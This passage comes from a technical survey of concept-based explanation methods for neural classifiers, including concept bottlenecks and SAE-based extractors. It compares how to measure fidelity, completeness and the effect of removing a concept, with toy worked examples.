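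MCD's importance scores require the network to be linear from the chosen layer to the output. Its importance maps also require the head to average over positions. ResNets and the Swin transformer meet both conditions. A vision transformer that classifies from a single summary token does not, because its final linear layer never receives the vectors at the other positions. MCD can still show where a concept is active in such a network.

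MCD's maps follow the coarse grid of the last layer, so they look blocky and may cut across objects. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues) replaces the grid positions with regions from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects in images. The resulting method, HU-MCD, uses the finest division of the image in which every region covers at least 1% of it. It sets the number of concepts to the average number of regions per image and then proceeds as MCD does.

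HU-MCD avoids ACE's stretched segments by leaving each region in place and passing a mask through the network along with the picture. After each convolution, the mask removes values that depend only on hidden pixels. An earlier version of this technique filled in a border around the visible part with the average of its neighbours, but a tightly outlined tyre would then fade into a uniform patch and lose its shape. Grobrügge and colleagues instead apply the first convolution to the unmasked picture and begin masking after it, which gives the network a narrow strip of the surroundings. They shrink the mask for regions larger than a quarter of the picture, because the outline of a large background would otherwise reveal the object it surrounds.

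This masking is specific to convolutional networks. A vision transformer could omit the hidden patches instead, but that would be a different procedure. The completeness relation also changes meaning and now splits the score that the head gives to a region on its own. Because the earlier layers are non-linear, the scores of the regions need not add up to the score of the whole image.

Vielhaben and colleagues' objection to ACE also applies here because the regions come from a model other than the classifier. If the classifier relies on a colour cast over the whole picture, no region will isolate it. Vielhaben and colleagues also warn against favouring readability when explaining trained models, because this can make a model appear more interpretable than it is. Cleaner regions make concepts easier to describe, but the classifier may not divide pictures the way people do.

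### Explaining a finished text classifier

Methods for text depend on how the network combines the text into one vector. ClassifSAE, from Le Bail and colleagues, takes that vector from a single token. It trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) together with a second classifier, which imitates the language model and takes only a small group of the SAE's concepts as input. The classifier's errors therefore help shape the concepts, pushing whatever matters to the labels into that group. Le Bail and colleagues applied the method to a language model trained to sort news stories and obtained concepts that they labelled "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam".

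ClassifSAE needs a token that carries the information behind the decision. This is a safe assumption in the last layer if the classification head uses only that token. It is less safe in earlier layers, because later layers can still draw on other tokens through attention, and that information bypasses the SAE. Apart from this requirement, ClassifSAE is close to a general extractor. For example, an image network that ends in one vector per image could in principle supply its input.

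NMF can't take negative activations, which is a problem in text models as it is in vision transformers, so Poché and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) lists the other extractors in their comparison as SAEs, ICA, PCA and SVD, all of which can take negative numbers. Fine-tuning makes it possible to compare NMF with these extractors, but the explanation then describes the fine-tuned model. Someone who wants to explain a text classifier already in use would have to show that the original and fine-tuned models decide alike, or choose an extractor that doesn't require fine-tuning.

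### Building the concepts into the network

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of concepts, usually chosen by people in advance, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applies this design to grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species, using concepts such as "bone spurs present" and "wing colour". The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as for the class.

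*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes three ways to train the two halves. In *independent* training, the second half learns from the true concept labels. In *sequential* training, it learns from the first half's predictions. In *joint* training, both halves learn at once. A user can correct a concept and see how the class changes. When the concept score is an arbitrary number rather than a probability, the usual practice is to set it to its 95th percentile for "present" and its 5th for "absent", according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

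Concept labels are expensive, so *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) starts from a trained network. It keeps the layers up to the cut, projects the activations onto concept directions, and trains a new predictor, a weighted sum with few non-zero weights, on the resulting scores. The directions can come from a separate collection of labelled pictures. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead uses a general extractor to find them in the network's activations. It has a multimodal language model describe and rate them, then trains a linear layer on a selection of them as the new head.

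In *FaCT* (Faithful Concept Traces), Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) build an image classifier from *B-cos* layers instead of standard layers. A B-cos layer has no added constants, and it multiplies each weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, so the output is large only when the two point the same way. For any one input x, the layer is equivalent to multiplying x by a matrix W(x) that depends on x. A stack of these layers is also equivalent to multiplying by one such matrix.

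FaCT requires a network made of B-cos layers. In the middle of this network it inserts an SAE whose encoder has no bias terms, and all later layers work from the SAE's reconstruction. The class score is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, even if many layers follow. Each concept score is likewise a sum of contributions from pixels. In one picture of a school bus, a concept for yellow from an early layer supplied 4.3% of the class score. The method works for convolutional networks and vision transformers, but the classifier it explains is the one that contains the SAE.

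These contributions are exact, but they don't predict what would happen if a concept were absent. Suppose a single B-cos unit has weights (1, 0), input (3, 4) and the cosine raised to the power 1. The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The second number in the input contributes zero to this output, but setting it to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights.

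*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes ECO-Concept, a text classifier that needs no concept labels. A language model turns each token into a vector, and a mechanism called slot attention divides each token's attention among 20 learned concepts. For most tokens, the attention goes to only a few concepts. A concept's score is the total attention it receives across the text, and a linear layer computes the class scores from these 20 totals alone.

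ECO-Concept also trains for readability. GPT-4o describes each concept from the ten texts that activate it most, and a smaller model uses the description to mark the matching words in other texts. Training reduces the difference between these marks and the concept's attention, with more weight on important concepts. It also suppresses concepts that GPT-4o cannot interpret. Vielhaben and colleagues' warning about readability applies less here, because training changes the classifier along with its description. For the same reason, ECO-Concept cannot explain an existing classifier.

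| Method | What it needs | Where it cannot run |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | pictures that divide into segments; a network that tolerates resizing | text |
| ICE | a feature map without negative values | most vision transformers; text |
| CRAFT | crops; activations without negative values | most vision transformers; text, unless adapted as in COCKATIEL |
| MCD | a linear head; averaging over positions for importance maps | heads with non-linear layers, except approximately |
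| HU-MCD | as MCD, plus convolutional layers and usable regions from Segment Anything | vision transformers; text |
| ClassifSAE | one vector that summarises the text | models whose decision bypasses that vector |
| Concept bottleneck | concept labels for the training data | a finished classifier |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | a trained network and a source of concept directions | the original head, which it replaces |
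| FaCT | B-cos layers throughout | ordinary networks |
| ECO-Concept | vectors for each token; a language model to judge concepts | a finished classifier; images |

### Are built-in concepts faithful by construction?

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) sets out the argument for building concepts into a model. Everything that reaches the output has to pass through the concepts, so they must account for the prediction. Sun and colleagues add that concepts introduced only after training are less trustworthy, because the network may not use them even if they describe its activations well.

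Sun and colleagues are right that a classifier may not use an extracted concept. But one can measure whether the head uses a direction, and if the head is linear, its weights show this directly. Training on a concept doesn't ensure its use either, because a bottleneck can learn to predict "wing colour" accurately and then give it no weight.

The argument establishes that the class score is a function of the concept scores, at least when the network cannot bypass them. It does not show how the network computes those scores or whether they mean what their names suggest. Sun and colleagues criticise a rival method because a language model assigns its concept scores and nobody can see how, but their own scores come from a language model's token vectors, which are no easier to inspect. Each vector also reflects the surrounding text, so the attention on one word may depend on words elsewhere in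 the text.

The best-known failure is *information leakage*. Suppose a network gives "yellow belly" a probability of 0.81 for one species of bird and 0.87 for another. Both numbers mean "probably yes", but the second half of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Joint training encourages this because anything that helps predict the class lowers the loss. In independent training, the second half learns from true concept labels, which lack these differences, though it still receives probabilities when in use, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This finding is only suggestive, because it relies on post-hoc interpretability methods whose own faithfulness is disputed.

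The random directions of Schmalwasser and colleagues make the problem plainer. Suppose that all activations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, so that h = U·z for some shorter vector z, and let c = P·h be the scores on at least m random directions. Then

h = U·(PU)⁺·c,

where (PU)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that also exists for matrices that aren't square. A new predictor can recover h from the meaningless scores and apply the original head to it. If that head is linear, so is the combined calculation. A predictor with few non-zero weights has less room for this. Still, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random concepts could reach competitive accuracy, so accuracy alone is no evidence that the named concepts did the work.

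They also identify two errors that can occur without any leakage. First, directions learned from one collection of pictures may not fit another in which the same property looks different. Second, when a vision-language model supplies the concept labels, its mistakes may be consistent. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but if the model always adds the label "clouds" wherever there is "sky", the bottleneck learns a single concept under two names.

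The new head of a post-hoc bottleneck may not reproduce the original head. The two inputs of the toy classifier happen to satisfy h3 = h1 + h2, so a bottleneck with concepts for h1 and h2 could compute the score for class A as 3·h1 + h2 and get the original scores of 7 and 5. In the new explanation, part of the score comes from the second concept, whereas the original head gives h2 no weight for class A and uses h3. On an input with activations (2, 3, 0), the original scores are 4 for A and 6 for B, but the bottleneck gives 9 and 6 and predicts A instead of B.

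Classifiers with similar accuracy can still differ in this way. Two that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20%. *Concepts from Representations* trains its new layer on the target labels rather than the original network's predictions, which adds to the risk, as the training target did for ConceptSHAP.

Some post-hoc bottlenecks make up for missing concepts with a *residual*, a second predictor that works directly from the activations and adds its output to the class scores. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* fits the residual last, with the concept part fixed, so that a user can drop it and see what the concepts achieve alone. But the residual bypasses the bottleneck, so *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it as a loss of faithfulness to the bottleneck. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that the residual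 improved performance only slightly on several datasets and did not make the predictions respond more strongly when a user corrected the concepts. The lack of a stronger response is expected because the residual never receives the corrected scores.

Zhang and colleagues point out that any explanation can become faithful in this sense. Replacing the network's final layers with ICE's approximation lowers accuracy by 2–5% with 30 or more concepts, and the explanation then agrees with the new classifier 100% of the time. For a developer who can still choose which model to deploy, the loss of accuracy may be acceptable. The replacement doesn't help an auditor who has to explain decisions the original network has already made, unless it reproduces those decisions, including the wrong ones.

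## Measuring whether the concepts suffice to recover the output

Replacing a network's final layers with a concept-based approximation produces a new classifier, but it can also test an explanation of the original one. If the concepts retain the information the head uses, the head should give nearly the same class scores for activations rebuilt from them as for the original activations. The test requires no concept labels or human judgment, and it is the same for text and images.

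### The procedure

An evaluator fits the encoder and decoder on one set of inputs and keeps a second set for testing. For each test input, the evaluator runs the unchanged head on both the activations h and their reconstruction ĥ, then compares the two sets of class scores.

Held-out inputs matter most for methods with many trainable parameters, such as SAEs, which can fit peculiarities of the inputs they were trained on. Kůr and colleagues, for instance, drew 25,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fitted the concepts on half of the pictures and computed every error on the other half.

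The choice of test inputs also matters when a method finds separate concepts for each class. Kumar and Ahuja point out that concepts fitted to pictures of dogs reconstruct the activations for pictures of cars poorly. An explanation may therefore account for the "dog" score of a dog picture but not that of a car picture. Zhang and colleagues' ICE method finds concepts separately for each class, but they checked only the score of each picture's true class. They therefore tested whether the concepts explain why the network recognised a dog, but not why it ruled out dogs in other pictures.

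### Comparing activations, scores and labels

*Reconstruction error* compares the activations themselves:

reconstruction error = √(mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²),

where the mean runs over the test inputs and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. *Fidelity error* makes the same comparison after the head:

fidelity error = √(mean of ‖g(h) − g(ĥ)‖²).

Both definitions come from Kůr and colleagues. A fidelity error of 3 may be large for one network and small for another, because nothing fixes the scale of the class scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide by the size of the scores:

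normalized class-score error = Σ|s − ŝ| / (Σ|s| + ε),

where s is the true class's score computed from h, ŝ is the same score computed from ĥ, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Kumar and Ahuja use a slightly different formula for the same measure. They divide the error by the true-class score for each input and then average the ratios. A single score near zero can dominate this average, so the two formulas can give very different results. Suppose the true-class scores of two inputs are 10 and 0.1 and both reconstructions are off by 1. The first formula gives 2/10.1, or about 0.2, and the second gives (0.1 + 10)/2, or about 5.

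*Recovery accuracy* is the share of inputs for which the head predicts the same label from h and ĥ, regardless of the scores. For classifiers, Le Bail and colleagues prefer it to reconstruction error because later layers may discard much of what the activations contain, and an explanation loses nothing by omitting what they discard.

In the toy classifier, whose explanation covers the first two activations and sets the third to zero, the comparison looks like this:

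| Input | h | ĥ | Scores from h (A, B) | Scores from ĥ (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 0) | 7, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Second | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 0) | 5, 4 | 2, 4 |

The activations of both inputs are off by 3, so the reconstruction error is 3. Each score for class A is off by 3 and each score for B is exact, so the fidelity error is 3. The normalized error for class A is (3 + 3)/(7 + 5) = 0.5. The first prediction stays A but the second changes to B, so recovery accuracy is 50%.

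The same error of 3 changed only the second input's label, because that decision was narrow. Recovery accuracy counts an error only when it changes the label, so it can hide large errors. In a test by Bhusal and colleagues, the ICE and CRAFT reconstructions kept the right label for pictures of English springer spaniels, but the class probabilities changed a lot. Fidelity error can mislead in the other direction. If a reconstruction raised every class score by 3, the fidelity error would be large even though the predictions and probabilities hadn't changed. Recovery accuracy is the natural measure for someone who wants to know why the classifier chose a label, but if the classifier's confidence matters too, one should also compare the probabilities.

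### The completeness score

All these measures depend on the explanation's own decoder, whereas the *completeness score* of Yeh and colleagues allows any decoder:

(best accuracy of g(M(c)) over all maps M − chance) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance).

Here M is any function that turns the concept scores c into activations, and chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they allow the same accuracy as the full network. In practice nobody can try every function, so Yeh and colleagues train one, using the same small network that ConceptSHAP uses as its decoder.

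For example, the paper's film-review classifier was right 90% of the time, and chance is 50%. Its four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which means an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 89%, when predicting from the concepts alone.

Accuracy here means agreement with the true labels, as in ConceptSHAP's training, so the score can be 1 even if the original and rebuilt classifiers are wrong on different inputs. It can exceed 1 if the trained map corrects some of the original classifier's mistakes. Recovery accuracy is safer in this respect because it compares the rebuilt classifier's predictions with the original's.

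The completeness score applies to a set of concepts, and Yeh and colleagues give an example in which it cannot be divided simply among them. A model receives several features, each present or absent with equal probability, and outputs 1 if the number present is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the features can still only guess the output, so those features have a completeness of 0, and adding the last one raises it to 1.

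### How the errors bound one another

Kůr and colleagues connect these ideas in one chain of inequalities. They define a *model completeness error*, which compares the original class scores with the best that any function q could compute from the concept scores:

model completeness error = smallest possible √(mean of ‖f(x) − q(c)‖²).

Unlike the score of Yeh and colleagues, this is an error, so 0 is the best value, and its target is the network's output instead of the true label. The function q may also replace the head. The theorem is

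model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the head's *Lipschitz constant*, the most by which the head can stretch the distance between two activation vectors. Formally, ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L·‖a − b‖ for all activation vectors a and b.

The first inequality holds because the explanation's decoder followed by the head is one of the functions q, so the best q does at least as well. For the second, the definition of L means that the difference in class scores for any input is at most L times the difference in activations. Squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and taking the square root gives the result.

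The bound depends mainly on two assumptions. A finite L must exist, as it does for weighted sums, ReLU and many other common layers. The three errors must also be measured on the same inputs, so a bound computed on one set of images isn't guaranteed to hold for another. If the reconstruction is perfect, both of the other errors are zero and L isn't needed.

When the head is linear, L is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. The toy head has weights (2, 0, 1) for A and (0, 2, 0) for B. These vectors are at right angles, so L is the length of the longer one, √5. The fidelity error is therefore at most √5 × 3, or about 6.7, and its actual value is 3. The bound is higher because it allows for an activation error along (2, 0, 1), the direction the head amplifies most. In this example, the activation error lies along the third activation, which the head multiplies by only 1.

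The bound is similarly loose in real networks. Kůr and colleagues tested five extractors on ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. When they cut the network just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound for every extractor, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the class scores. It was about a tenth of the bound when they cut one step earlier, where the activations still form a spatial map, because the head then averages over 49 positions and errors at different positions partly cancel out.

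A trained network's weights are fixed, and so is the factor by which its head can multiply the reconstruction error. The bound therefore shows that the reconstruction error limits how much the predictions can change, although this limit cannot be calculated from the reconstruction error alone. Bhusal and colleagues overstate the point when they argue that a small reconstruction error gives no control over the predictions because the head could multiply it by an arbitrarily large factor.

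### Why the inequalities do not run backwards

The fidelity error can be small even when the reconstruction error is large. In the toy classifier, the head's two weight vectors can serve as the concept directions. Projecting the activations onto them changes the first input to (2.8, 1, 1.4) and the second to (2, 2, 1). The reconstruction error is about 2, yet the head still returns exactly 7 and 2 for the first input and 5 and 4 for the second. The projection removes only components at right angles to both weight vectors, which do not affect the head's output.

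Reconstruction error can rank methods in the wrong order. Bhusal and colleagues compared ICE, CRAFT and their own method, FACE, on ImageNet images using ResNet-34. ICE had the lowest mean squared reconstruction error, at 0.296, followed by CRAFT at 0.451 and FACE at 0.497. The order reversed when they used KL divergence to measure how far the class probabilities had moved, with 0.359 for ICE, 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.220 for FACE. FACE's low value is expected because it trains on this divergence, but CRAFT doesn't and still had a lower divergence than ICE.

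A small model completeness error does not imply a small fidelity error either. The original toy explanation, with concepts for h1 and h2, has a fidelity error of 3. But a different decoder could return (c₁, c₂, 3) instead of (c₁, c₂, 0). The head would then reproduce all four class scores exactly, so the model completeness error is 0. With this decoder, the classifier's accuracy stays at 100%. Chance is 50%, so the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1. With the explanation's own decoder, accuracy is 50% and the same formula gives 0.

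The concepts are the same in both cases. The new decoder has only memorised the value 3 for the third activation, which fails on other inputs. For activations of (2, 3, 0), the network predicts B by 6 to 4, but the new decoder restores (2, 3, 3), which changes the prediction to A by 7 to 6. The original decoder happens to restore these activations exactly.

PCA adds the average activations back as a constant when it reconstructs the activations, whereas NMF adds no constant. Zhang and colleagues mention this as one reason PCA had better fidelity than NMF in their tests, so part of PCA's advantage may come from information that belongs to no concept.

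### When the decoder does the work

The toy decoder had to memorise only one number, but a neural network can memorise far more. In the extreme case, q can be any function. If the test set is finite and no two inputs in it have exactly the same concept scores, a lookup table recovers every output, and the model completeness error on that set is 0 whatever the concepts are. A single random direction would usually give each input a different score. The error is therefore informative only if the evaluator fits q on some inputs and measures the error on others.

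Yeh and colleagues keep the original head, partly so that the score reflects the given model, but a sufficiently flexible map can still make the head produce any class scores if the head is linear and its class weight vectors are linearly independent. Under those conditions, for any list of class scores there are activations that produce it, and the map can output those activations.

Kumar and Ahuja show that this measurement can go badly wrong. They built two explanations by hand for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The "perfect" explanation gave each class a single concept, whose direction was the head's weight vector for that class. The other used random directions. They then measured how often the label computed from the concepts matched the network's.

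| How the activations are rebuilt | Perfect concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the concept directions | 100% | 3.3% |
| By a trained map, cross-entropy loss | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| By a trained map, absolute error in class scores | 6.1% | 6.1% |

Direct reconstruction gives the expected results. With the trained map and its usual loss, however, random concepts looked almost perfect and perfect concepts looked almost useless. The map has about a million trainable parameters. Pictures of one class tend to have similar activations, so even a random direction probably gives them a characteristic score, which the map can learn to recognise. The map recovered the labels but not the class scores, and on average the true class's score was off by about 180 times its own size.

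The 9% for perfect concepts has a different cause. Kumar and Ahuja used one map for all classes and computed each class score from that class's concept alone. If the 101 weight vectors are linearly independent, a map that multiplies the concept score by a fixed vector would reproduce every class score. The perfect concepts are then complete by definition, but training failed to find this map. A trained completeness score can therefore be too low as well as too high, and judging by the third row, the loss function may matter more than the concepts.

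This experiment is a harsher test of the completeness score than ordinary use. Yeh and colleagues give the map all the concepts together, and in their tests it did not make every set score well. The completeness score dropped considerably when they removed the completeness term from their search for concepts. Kůr and colleagues likewise found little hidden information in real concepts. They trained new functions to predict ResNet-50's class scores from the concept scores, and the error on held-out pictures was at most about 9% lower than with the original decoder and head. For k-means just before the final layer, the error did not improve, because concept scores close to either zero or one leave little for a new function to use. A better function might exist, so the gap could be larger than 9%.

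These results don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Kůr and colleagues compared whole lists of class scores, while Kumar and Ahuja counted matching labels, which are much easier to recover. When comparing explanations, it makes sense to report the result from the explanation's own decoder first, then the result from the trained map, along with the map's size. A large gap between the two results means that the concept scores contain information the explanation doesn't show how to use. Running the same map on the same number of random directions gives a baseline, and a high completeness score isn't justified for concepts that barely beat it.

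The random directions used as a baseline can also be highly complete while making no sense to people, and they reveal nothing about the network's reasons. When concepts have both properties, the network may be basing its decisions on other concepts that are hard to explain, as Yeh and colleagues suggest, but the two properties alone don't show that it is.

### Choosing the number of concepts

Zhang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts per class on ResNet-50 models for ImageNet and for 200 bird species. Fidelity rose with the number of concepts for all three extractors. It was highest for PCA and lowest for k-means. NMF was close to PCA at first but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. They attribute this to PCA keeping its existing directions when it adds a concept, whereas NMF has to find a new balance among all its concepts.

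A linear head uses only one direction per class, so as many concepts as classes are enough for perfect fidelity, as with the projection onto the toy head's weight vectors. Those concepts would explain almost nothing, because each amounts to "whatever makes the network predict class A". For a two-class problem, even one direction is enough to recover the label. High recovery accuracy is therefore easy to reach on tasks with few classes. Le Bail and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from each of seven text models on tasks with two to four classes. Average recovery accuracy was between 89% and 99.8% for all five methods they compared, including two that don't use the model's predictions in training. When scores are this high, recovery accuracy can still reveal a bad set of concepts, but it hardly helps in choosing among decent ones.

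People can keep only a few items in mind at once, which Kumar and Ahuja cite as a reason to prefer short explanations. They note that earlier work set the number of concepts more or less arbitrarily, for example at 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT. They propose instead to plot error against the number of concepts and stop where the curve flattens.

They drew such curves for seven methods on the 101-class image task. Their error compares the network's output with a weighted sum of the explanation's concept scores, so unlike the fidelity error, it also rises when the importance scores are bad. Only MCD and HU-MCD, the two methods that use subspaces, improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD did better with few concepts and MCD with many, so a comparison at a single number of concepts could have favoured either. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP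 and CDISCO, a method based on singular value decomposition, barely improved or got worse on at least one of the two error measures.

For ICE, the flat curve is surprising given the rising fidelity that Zhang and colleagues found, probably because the two tests measure different things. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the score of the true class, using concepts fitted to that class. Kumar and Ahuja required every class score for every picture, and additional concepts for dogs do little to explain a car picture's "dog" score. A flat curve in their test may thus mean that the concepts come from too narrow a set of inputs and that adding more of the same kind won't help.

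The point where a curve flattens depends on the measure too. Bhusal and colleagues found that FACE gained little beyond 25 concepts on two of their three datasets, but they measured this by removing and inserting concepts, not by reconstruction. A flat stretch also doesn't prove that more concepts would add nothing. In the odd-or-even example of Yeh and colleagues, the curve stays at zero until the last concept is added.

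A practical approach is to decide how many concepts the reader can use, then measure fidelity error and recovery accuracy on held-out inputs with different numbers of concepts up to that limit. Repeating this with several random seeds shows whether a change in either measure is more than noise. A reasonable choice is the smallest number of concepts beyond which the gains are no larger than the variation between seeds. If the error is still high at the limit, the explanation is incomplete at any length the reader could follow, and it is better to report the remaining error than to double the number of concepts.

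Methods should have the same budget when their curves are compared, but the number of concepts can be a poor measure of that budget. One MCD concept may span several directions, each with its own score. Kumar and Ahuja gave the SAE 505 concepts in total, of which it could use five at a time, and gave the other methods five for each of 101 classes. This is a sensible attempt at parity, but choosing five concepts from a pool of 505 still gives the SAE more options than five fixed concepts would.

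Better fidelity may also make the importance scores less reliable. When Kůr and colleagues used a non-linear decoder just before the final layer, going from 5 to 50 concepts brought the reconstructed class scores closer to the original ones. But the typical gap between the reconstructed score and the sum of the importance scores, computed by removing one concept at a time, grew from 0.87 to 4.46. Linear decoders avoided this problem because the head at that point was linear too.

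## Measuring what changes when a concept is removed

Fidelity and completeness measure a set of concepts as a whole, and a set can recover every class score while including concepts that the head does not use. *Ablation* tests the concepts individually. An evaluator removes one concept, runs the rest of the network and records how much the output changes. If an explanation gives "wheel" the highest importance for the class "car", removing it should lower the score for "car".

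The evaluator has to decide where to remove the concept, how to remove it and what to record. Kumar and Ahuja collected the ablation tests that accompanied five image methods, and no two tests were based on the same choices.

| Method | Where | How | What the test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | pixels | grey fill | accuracy |
| MCD | pixels | inpainting (an image model fills the gap) | accuracy |
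| HU-MCD | pixels | masking inside the network | accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | pixels | grey fill | number of classes whose accuracy falls by over 80% |
| CDISCO, second test | weights | zero | accuracy |
| CRAFT | concept scores | zero | class score |

### Where to remove a concept and what to record

Removing pixels tests the whole network, including the layers before the cut, but it requires the concept to occupy its own region of the image. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives the example of "snake body" and "scaly texture". Masking either one hides almost the same pixels, so the test can't tell them apart. A concept defined by a relation between parts is hard to mask at all. Deleting words has similar limits, since it can remove "overpriced" from a complaint but not the complaint's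 sarcasm.

Changing the activations or the concept scores avoids this problem and works the same way for text and images, but it tests only the head. Setting weights to zero disables the concept for every input at once.

For the output, Le Bail and colleagues use three quantities: the change in accuracy, the share of labels that flip, and the *total variation distance*,

TVD = ½·(|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …),

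where p and q are the class probabilities before and after the removal. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other classes. Another option is the KL divergence between p and q.

Each of these measures can miss changes. Accuracy stays the same if the removal corrects one label and makes another wrong. Label flips, like recovery accuracy, leave out changes that don't cross the decision boundary. The score of a single class doesn't reflect changes in the other classes' scores. For example, on the toy classifier's second input, (1, 2, 3), removing the concept for h2 leaves the score for A at 5 but lowers the score for B from 4 to 0. When softmax is used to turn the scores into probabilities, the probability of A rises from 0.73 to 0.99, so the TVD is 0.26.

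In Le Bail and colleagues' experiments, the extraction methods ranked in the same order on all three quantities. Which quantity one uses may therefore matter less than how one removes the concept.

### The smallest change that removes a linear concept

Concepts differ in how strongly they are present. Subtracting the same amount from every input would wipe out a weak concept and leave most of a strong one, which makes the comparison unfair. Li and colleagues therefore look for the activations h′ that are as close as possible to h but have a concept score of zero. For a linear concept, whose score is v·h, the problem is

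minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to v·h′ = 0.

The standard method is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ:

‖h′ − h‖² + λ·(v·h′).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to h′ is zero:

2(h′ − h) + λv = 0, so h′ = h − (λ/2)·v.

The best change thus runs along v and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. Putting this h′ into the constraint gives v·h − (λ/2)·(v·v) = 0, so λ/2 = (v·h)/(v·v), and

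h′ = h − (v·h / v·v)·v.

Geometrically, this projects h onto the flat surface where the concept score is zero. Any other point on that surface is further from h.

Many SAE concepts have a threshold. Their score is ReLU(v·h + b), which is zero unless v·h + b is positive. If the concept is inactive, nothing needs to change. Otherwise the same derivation gives

h′ = h − ((v·h + b) / v·v)·v,

which lowers the activations only as far as the threshold. Take the direction v = (1, 0, 0) with b = −1 and the first toy input, (2, 1, 3). The concept score is 1, the removal lowers h1 from 2 to 1, and the score for class A falls from 7 to 5. Without the threshold, the projection would set h1 to 0 and the score would fall to 3. The threshold version switches the concept off according to the encoder, but the head still receives some of the direction.

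Li and colleagues also consider adding a concept instead of removing it, by moving the activations a tiny distance along v and recording how fast the output changes. Yamauchi and colleagues do the same with larger steps, set to a small fraction of the length of h. Both procedures measure sensitivity, which differs from the effect of removal because a classifier can be very sensitive to a concept that a given picture doesn't contain. In the toy classifier, the score for A rises by 2 for each unit of h1 on both inputs, whereas removing h1 lowers it by 4 points on the first input and 2 on the second.

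### Starting from the activations or from the reconstruction

An evaluator can remove the concept from the original activations h, as Li and colleagues do, or from the reconstruction ĥ, as Le Bail and colleagues do. The toy explanation reconstructs h1 and h2 and sets h3 to zero, so h and ĥ differ only in the third activation. Removing concept 1, which stands for h1, gives the following results.

| Input | Start from | Scores before (A, B) | Scores after (A, B) | Label |
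|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | h = (2, 1, 3) | 7, 2 | 3, 2 | stays A |
| First | ĥ = (2, 1, 0) | 4, 2 | 0, 2 | flips to B |
| Second | h = (1, 2, 3) | 5, 4 | 3, 4 | flips to B |
| Second | ĥ = (1, 2, 0) | 2, 4 | 0, 4 | stays B |

On the first input, removing concept 1 changes the label only if one starts from the reconstruction. The real classifier would still have chosen A, because h3 supplies 3 points that the explanation omits. On the second input, removing concept 1 changes the real classifier's label, but not the reconstruction's, because the reconstruction already had the wrong label.

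The score for A falls by 4 on the first input and 2 on the second, whether the evaluator starts from h or ĥ. The two drops are always equal when the head is linear and the evaluator subtracts the same vector from both, because the part of h that ĥ omits contributes equally before and after the subtraction. If the evaluator measures label flips or probabilities, or if the head is non-linear, the starting point can change the result. Someone who wants to explain the original classifier should start from h, or at least report the fidelity alongside any effect measured from ĥ.

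### Deletion and insertion curves

Removing one concept at a time misses concepts that can substitute for each other, so a *deletion curve* plots the output as concepts are removed cumulatively. Fel and colleagues start from the reconstruction, set the most important concept's score to zero, then the next, and record the output after each step. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means the highest-ranked concepts contributed most of the class score.

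An *insertion curve* starts with all concept scores at zero and restores them. A larger area under the curve indicates a better ranking only if the most important concept is restored first, but Fel and colleagues write that they add concepts in increasing order of importance. A third test, *C-μFidelity*, removes random groups of concepts and correlates the output with the importance of the concepts in each group.

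For example, one NMF solution for the toy classifier has two concepts that contribute 6 and 1 of the 7 points for class A on the first input. Removing the larger concept first lowers the score from 7 to 1 and then to 0. The area under this curve is 2.25 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. Removing the smaller concept first lowers the score from 7 to 6 and then to 0, and the area is 4.75. The larger area shows that the second ranking is wrong.

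Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of the importance scores, so importances of 6 and 1 give the same curve as 100 and 99. When the head is linear, removing a concept changes the class score by the same amount whatever has already been removed, so any method that ranks concepts by their true contributions gets the best possible curve. Just before the last layer, the curves therefore can't distinguish gradient times input from occlusion. They can still reveal a poor ranking. *CRAFT* reports that ranking concepts by Sobol indices gave better curves than ranking them by TCAV, on 100,000 ImageNet images with five seeds. With a linear head, TCAV scores every concept 0 or 1, so many concepts tie.

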